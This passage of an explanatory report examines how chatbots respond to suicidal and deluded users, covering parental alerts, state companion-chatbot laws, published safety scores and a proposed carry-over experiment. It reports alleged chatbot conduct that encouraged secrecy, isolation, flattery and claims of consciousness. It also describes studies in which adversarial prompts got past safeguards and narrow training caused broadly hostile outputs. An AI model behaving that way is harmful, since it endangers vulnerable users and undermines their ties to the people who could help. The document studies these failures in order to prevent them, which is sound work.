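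Whether parental alerts do more good than privacy depends on how many teenagers stop disclosing danger because of them, and how often the alerts get help to those who still disclose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 teenagers in danger would tell a private chatbot about it, and the chatbot would persuade 20 of them to get help. If the company introduces parental alerts, 40 keep quiet and 60 still disclose. The alerts must then get help to a third of those 60 to match the result under privacy. If they get help to half, 30 teenagers receive it, which is more than with privacy. If they get help to only a quarter, 15 receive it, which is fewer than with privacy.

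OpenAI could measure and publish how often parents found an alert justified and whether teenagers disclosed less after the alerts began.

Parents are usually close enough to act the same night, and they have a recognised responsibility for the child. But a parent may be abusive, or may react badly to something else in the conversation, such as the child's sexuality. OpenAI tries to limit these risks by having trained reviewers check possible signs of serious self-harm and sharing only what a parent or emergency responder needs to protect the child. Parents don't have access to the conversations by default.

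For adults, OpenAI's trusted contacts avoid part of the dispute because the user agrees to the arrangement in advance. Their main weakness is that they depend on this agreement. Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want to burden anyone, and they may never name a contact.

The case against calling emergency services without the user's consent is stronger than the case against contacting a friend, because police officers can use force. OpenAI's apparent policy of not calling the police for adults at risk of self-harm spares them an unwanted visit but can leave someone alone in an emergency.

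### What the laws require

The United States has no federal statute on companion chatbots. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker, counted twelve state laws on them in eleven states as of 25 October 2026. Six states also had laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots.

Every state law on companion chatbots passed by mid-2026 required a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In Georgia and Washington, the protocol must also cover eating disorders, and in Connecticut and Rhode Island, it must also cover threats to other people. MultiState lists no state that requires a protocol for delusions.

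New York and California have each passed two of the main laws:

| Law | In force | Protects | Suicide and self-harm | Delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Since 5 November 2025 | All users | Requires a protocol to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user | No protocol |
| California, SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | All users, with extra duties towards minors | Requires a protocol to prevent harmful content and refer the user | No mention |
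| New York, 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Under-18s | Bars certain harmful messages; the 2025 protocol covers minors too | No mention in published summaries |
| California, Adam's Law | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Under-18s | Requires a crisis protocol, with extra steps for an imminent threat | Not among its listed prohibitions |

New York's first law makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm and refer the user to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

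California's SB 243 (full text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires companies to publish their suicide protocols and lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* describes laws in Oregon and Washington that build on SB 243 and take effect in January 2027.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and to describe their protocols. It does not require them to report the number of harmful replies, so the referral count could be misleading. Adam Raine's chats contained many referrals, but a count of them would not include anything ChatGPT did to isolate or encourage him.

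Both states require chatbots to identify themselves as AI in some circumstances. This requirement comes closest to addressing delusions, but it helps only with beliefs about the chatbot itself. Reminding Miriam that she is talking to software would not change her mind about the weather forecast. New York requires the reminder every three hours for all users, while SB 243 requires it that often only for users known to be minors, and also requires a suggestion to take a break. Adam was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March 2025, so he would have seen the reminder at most once on a typical day.

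California's second law, Adam's Law, is named after him. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it. The text published by CalMatters (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, half of Adam's reported use. Only a parent can change those limits. The law also turns off memory between conversations by default, but exempts information needed for the child's safety, which should allow features such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

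Several of its prohibitions closely match the families' allegations. Companies must take reasonable measures to ensure that a chatbot does not discourage a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, claim a special understanding of the child, or encourage the child to hide their use of it. They must also try to prevent it from diagnosing a child, as Gemini allegedly did to the 13-year-old whose lawyers sued Google in November.

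California's new chatbot law requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm to either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than the duty to alert parents reported in Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, and implied by the sponsors' summary. The company must tell the child about any notification, and it should not notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable, even if it earlier chose the crisis line.

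The law is less clear about neutral information on suicide methods. It targets statements that promote or encourage suicide, and a factual answer might do neither. SB 243 refers more broadly to preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". That phrase could cover factual answers, but SB 243 does not define it.

New York's second law, signed on 28 October, also regulates how the chatbot talks. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law prohibits messages to children that use flattery, encourage secrecy or suggest that the chatbot has emotions. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists "flattery or sycophancy" among the features barred by the bill the legislature passed. According to the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project (2026), that bill also prohibited promoting suicide and encouraging children to avoid trusted adults.

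The rules against flattery and claims of sentience in the two newer laws could protect a child with delusions. Adam's Law also requires companies to assess and reduce the risk of severe psychological harm to children, which might include a delusion. But a chatbot could still find the pattern in young Miriam's transcripts without praising her or claiming to be conscious. None of these protections covers adults such as Gavalas or Ceccanti, whose chatbots allegedly claimed to be conscious.

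These rules may also make it harder to comfort a suicidal child. A chatbot is probably allowed to say "That sounds painful", but "I'm worried about you", a natural thing to tell someone in danger, suggests that the chatbot has feelings. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection, told the Associated Press that broad wording in New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

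Courts may have to decide which products these laws cover. Most states exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, according to MultiState, and a company might claim that exemption for a general assistant. California's law looks harder to avoid because it covers any human-like chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts productivity tools only if people use them for nothing else. Adam used ChatGPT for help with geometry but also confided in it for months, so that exemption may not apply to it.

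## Whether making a model safer on one harm makes it safer on the other

If sycophancy causes both harms, training a model to respond well to people like Daniel should also improve its responses to people like Miriam, which would make developers' work easier. The most detailed public evidence on whether this happens is in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's safety tests. OpenAI has scored self-harm and delusions separately in its cards since October 2025.

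### How OpenAI scores replies

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) first reported the separate scores. OpenAI gives a model difficult conversations and has another model check each reply against company policy. The not_unsafe score is the share of replies that break no policy, so a score of 0.273 means that about 27% of replies passed.

Three of the categories matter here:

- Self-harm has two tests, called "intent" and "instructions". The names match categories in OpenAI's moderation classifier, where "intent" covers people who say they are harming themselves or mean to, and "instructions" covers content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it.
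- "Mental health" is much narrower than it sounds. It covers conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, so Miriam belongs in it and Daniel does not.
- Emotional reliance has a category of its own.

OpenAI publishes no separate score for replies that encourage secrecy. A reply that discourages Daniel from telling his sister might break the self-harm policy, the emotional reliance policy or both.

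In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains that these tests measure only whether the model violated a policy. A reply that gives Daniel a phone number and ends the discussion might pass, although it would do little for him.

Score levels also can't be compared across categories, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that most of these conversations are very long and already contain bad replies from older models. Choosing cases this way can distort the scores. Suppose two equally safe models each fail in 5% of conversations, but not in the same ones. On a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, that model would score 0 and the other about 0.95. The mental health test was new in October 2025, while the self-harm tests were older, so some of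 the gap between their scores may come from when OpenAI collected the cases.

### The 2025 scores

Each row of the table compares two models using scores from the same system card, because OpenAI's scores for a model can change from one card to the next. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which has only one self-harm score. "Thinking" models are OpenAI's reasoning models, and "Instant" models answer faster.

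| Comparison | Self-harm: intent | Self-harm: instructions | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August to October | 0.874 → 0.933 | 0.805 → 0.890 | 0.273 → 0.926 | 0.507 → 0.976 |
| The same two models, rerun in November | 0.893 → 0.893 | 0.858 → 0.943 | 0.251 → 0.944 | 0.688 → 0.986 |
| GPT-5 Instant (October) to GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.893 → 0.909 | 0.943 → 0.950 | 0.944 → 0.883 | 0.986 → 0.945 |
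| GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.959 → 0.958 | 0.979 → 0.950 | 0.466 → 0.684 | 0.812 → 0.785 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.925 → 0.938 (single score) | – | 0.883 → 0.995 | 0.945 → 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.937 → 0.963 (single score) | – | 0.684 → 0.915 | 0.785 → 0.955 |

The October update made the model safer on both harms, removing 90% of the failures on mental health and a little under half of those on each self-harm test. But OpenAI aimed the update at psychosis and mania, self-harm and emotional reliance all at once, so the model could have improved on all three even if training on one had no effect on the others.

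The November rerun gives reason to distrust small differences. The gain on self-harm intent disappeared, and the August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18 points although OpenAI gave it the same version label. The gain on mental health remained, and it is too large to result only from how OpenAI chose the cases, since GPT-5 Thinking, another model that differed from the August default, scored only 0.466 on the same test.

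Other measurements of the October update show improvements of different sizes. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports another set of OpenAI tests, in which the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, while the psychosis figures matched the card's. OpenAI also asked clinicians to review more than 1,800 replies. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide than with GPT-4o, but only 39% fewer about psychosis and mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The automated tests had shown the larger improvement on delusions. Different baselines may partly explain the disagreement, because the clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o and the card compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

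In the November scores, GPT-5 Thinking failed less than half as often as the October version of GPT-5 Instant on both self-harm tests (4.1% against 10.7% for intent, and 2.1% against 5.7% for instructions), but more than nine times as often on mental health (53.4% against 5.6%). Both models took the same tests, so the comparison holds even if some tests were harder than others. If a single general quality of "safety" determined all the scores, the model that did better on self-harm should also have done better on delusions.

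Moving every distressed user to the same model could therefore help some and not others. Judging by these scores, OpenAI's switch from its reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant for many conversations with distressed users was clearly better for Miriam but may have been slightly worse for Daniel. However, hard test cases are weak evidence of how often either model failed in ordinary use.

Between the October model and GPT-5.1 Instant, the score for self-harm intent rose 1.6 points, while the score for mental health fell 6.1 points. OpenAI doesn't give the number of conversations in each test, but if there were 500, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about two points between equally safe models. The fall in the mental health score would be much harder to explain by chance. However, OpenAI's early measurements in live use suggested a slight improvement on mental health, with low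 statistical confidence.

The reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. From GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, the mental health score improved by 22 points, but the failure rate on self-harm instructions rose from 2.1% to 5.0%.

With GPT-5.2 Instant, the mental health score rose by 11 points and the self-harm score by about one. The self-harm score had less room to rise, so the percentage drop in failures is a fairer measure. Failures fell by 96% for mental health and 17% for self-harm. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the figures were closer, at 73% and 41%. OpenAI says little about what it changed in training for either model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the self-harm gains came from work on self-harm or from work on delusions.

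OpenAI's safeguards offer a rough test of the other direction, whether protecting against self-harm also protects against delusions, because OpenAI says its first safeguards "prioritized acute self-harm". GPT-5 Thinking still failed more than half of the mental health cases, which suggests that the early work did not carry over strongly to delusions. Some of it may have carried over, but there is no version without the self-harm training for comparison.

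### Scores from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding kind of test, in which another model plays a difficult user who reacts to each reply, rather than following a fixed conversation. The score is the share of all the tested model's replies, not just the last one, that break no policy. These tests leave out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in ChatGPT.

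The scores below for the Instant models come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and the rest come from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Self-harm | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.904 | 0.753 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.955 | 0.975 |
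| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.977 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.868 | 0.820 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.856 | 0.991 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.947 | 0.985 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.905 | 0.989 |

The self-harm and mental health scores both rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In the Instant series, the share of replies that broke the self-harm policy then rose from 2.4% to 8.7% by GPT-5.5 Instant, while the mental health score stayed almost perfect. The self-harm score also fell on the older kind of test, which uses fixed conversations, from 0.936 to 0.878.

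OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. However, most of the fall came earlier, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, and OpenAI gives no significance test for that step. The steady mental health score is also less reassuring than it looks, because several models already score 1.000 on that test. The test can't register further improvement and may now be too easy to reveal a modest decline.

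The change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol seems to be an even clearer example of a model improving on one harm without clearly improving on the other. Mental health failures fell from 18.0% of replies to 0.9%, while self-harm failures rose from 13.2% to 14.4%. On fixed conversations, though, the self-harm score improved from 0.917 to 0.945, so it is safer to conclude that performance on self-harm did not clearly change.

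The size of the mental health gain is doubtful too. In April 2026 OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.981 on mental health and 0.937 on self-harm, but by July both scores were much lower. OpenAI says it compares new models with recent snapshots of older ones, so it may have changed GPT-5.5 in the meantime. It might also have changed the test. The July scores for the three older Thinking models are identical to the April ones, which suggests that OpenAI reused them without running those models again. Sol's mental health score is one point higher than GPT-5.5's April score.

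GPT-5.5's two scores both fell, which could be because the harms share a cause or because the grader was stricter. Across the seven Thinking and GPT-5.6 models in the table, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.37. With so few models, several of them closely related, this is consistent with either no connection or quite a strong one.

The three GPT-5.6 models are easier to compare because OpenAI released them together. Their mental health scores are within 0.6 points of one another, but their self-harm scores differ by as much as 9 points. Sol has the best score on mental health and the worst on self-harm. It broke the self-harm policy almost three times as often as Terra, but a company that tested only for delusions might have missed this and would have had no reason to prefer Terra.

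OpenAI also estimated how Sol would behave in ordinary use by having it write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and labelling the results automatically. It predicted that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total. The only other statistically significant change was a rise in disallowed sexual content. This fits the idea that replies to deluded users can improve without a detectable change in replies to suicidal users, but a small change in such rare replies would be easy to miss.

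Safety on both harms improved together again in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no significant change from their predecessors on any of these tests. OpenAI says that it taught Astra how to respond to signs of mental health challenges and changed its training in many other ways. As with the October 2025 update, the joint improvement therefore doesn't show that making a model safer on one harm makes it safer on the other.

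Some of the GPT-6 tests still cover only one of the two harms. OpenAI tested whether Astra could recognise danger that emerges over a whole conversation, but only for self-harm and violence. Its tests for users under 18 have six categories, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, but none for delusions. Good scores on those tests would therefore be weak evidence of how Astra treats a 15-year-old in Miriam's position.

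### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, and began withdrawing it three days later. Neither the update nor its withdrawal could have affected his conversations.

The dates also weaken a simple version of the sycophancy explanation. OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o that it considered more balanced. Adam had probably been using that version, or one close to it, in his last weeks. If so, the conduct his parents describe came from a model that OpenAI regarded as acceptable on sycophancy. Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking died by suicide that summer, months after the rollback. Sycophancy may still have contributed, because the restored version could also have been too agreeable, but the dates suggest that removing the worst flattery was not enough to make ChatGPT safe for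 suicidal users.

OpenAI's rollback of a sycophantic model could have been a useful natural experiment, because it changed how agreeable the model was over a few days, apparently without changing its suicide training. Running the same self-harm and delusion tests on both versions would have shown whether the more sycophantic one did worse on each. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, and it later admitted that its launch process had not included a specific test for sycophancy.

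### Results from outside OpenAI

In *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 16 conditions from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They used four kinds of adversarial prompt, written to get past a model's safeguards. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached 100% in some cases.

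Depression and suicide are closely connected, so if training a model to respond safely about suicide doesn't reliably make it respond safely about depression, there is little reason to assume that it does so for delusions. The prompts for different conditions may not have been equally hard, but a failure rate of 100% means that little protection carried over, at least against those prompts.

Anthropic also tests the harms separately. Its December 2025 report, *Protecting the well-being of our users*, gave results for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Opus 4.5 in 86%. In another test, an AI auditor held conversations with the models, and a different model scored the results for sycophancy and for encouragement of delusions. The 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both. Responses to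 suicidal and deluded users therefore improved in the same generation of models, but Anthropic had been working on both problems, so the results don't show whether progress on one helped with the other.

Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations in which older versions of Claude had replied badly. When the subject was suicide or self-harm, Opus 4.5 got the conversation back on course 70% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 73% of the time. When the problem was sycophancy, the rates were only 10% for Opus 4.5 and 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The sycophancy cases may have been harder, but the ability to recover from a dangerous exchange about suicide did not guarantee that a model could stop agreeing with a user after earlier flattery.

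### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether safety training on one harm carries over to the other, researchers could train four copies of the same model and test each copy on both harms. They would train one on conversations with suicidal users, one on conversations with deluded users and one on both. The fourth would get the same amount of safety training on an unrelated subject, such as fraud, because any extra safety training might make a model more cautious in general. The tests would use conversations that none of the copies had seen.

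Suppose, with invented numbers, that the copy trained on fraud fails 40% of the delusion test, the copy trained on delusions fails 10%, and the copy trained only on suicide fails 34%. Compared with the fraud copy, training on delusions cut failures by 30 percentage points and training on suicide cut them by 6, so a fifth of the benefit carried over. The fraction could be quite different on the suicide test, because delusion training might improve suicide safety more or less than suicide training improves delusion safety.

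The researchers would need to separate training conversations about delusions from those that also involve suicide. If the delusion set included users like Jonathan Gavalas, whose alleged reason for dying depended on a false belief, the model would also be learning about suicide. The researchers should also count unnecessary refusals, because a model that refused to discuss anything upsetting would do well on both tests without being helpful. They would need to repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same procedure can produce somewhat different models.

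Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether making a model safer on suicide also makes it safer on delusions, or the reverse. Such an experiment would not be especially difficult. OpenAI already has separate guidelines for the two subjects, and outside researchers could use a model that anyone can download. Simulated users would be enough, so the experiment would not need to put anyone at risk.

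A related result suggests that some carry-over is possible. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects, at least when it makes a model worse.

The other result comes from Lu and colleagues, who limited how far a model could drift from its assistant character. The limit helped in the simulated conversation about suicide and also in one where a different model had been encouraging a user's delusions about AI consciousness. It did not target either harm, so the result is some evidence that the two can share a mechanism. But the result comes from one conversation of each kind, and the method alters the model while it is running rather than training it on one harm.

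A good version of the experiment would also score information about methods, secrecy and praise of death separately. If sycophancy is the shared cause, a model trained only to stop agreeing with Miriam should become less willing to agree that Daniel's sister doesn't need to know. There is much less reason to expect its answers to Daniel's questions about methods to change.
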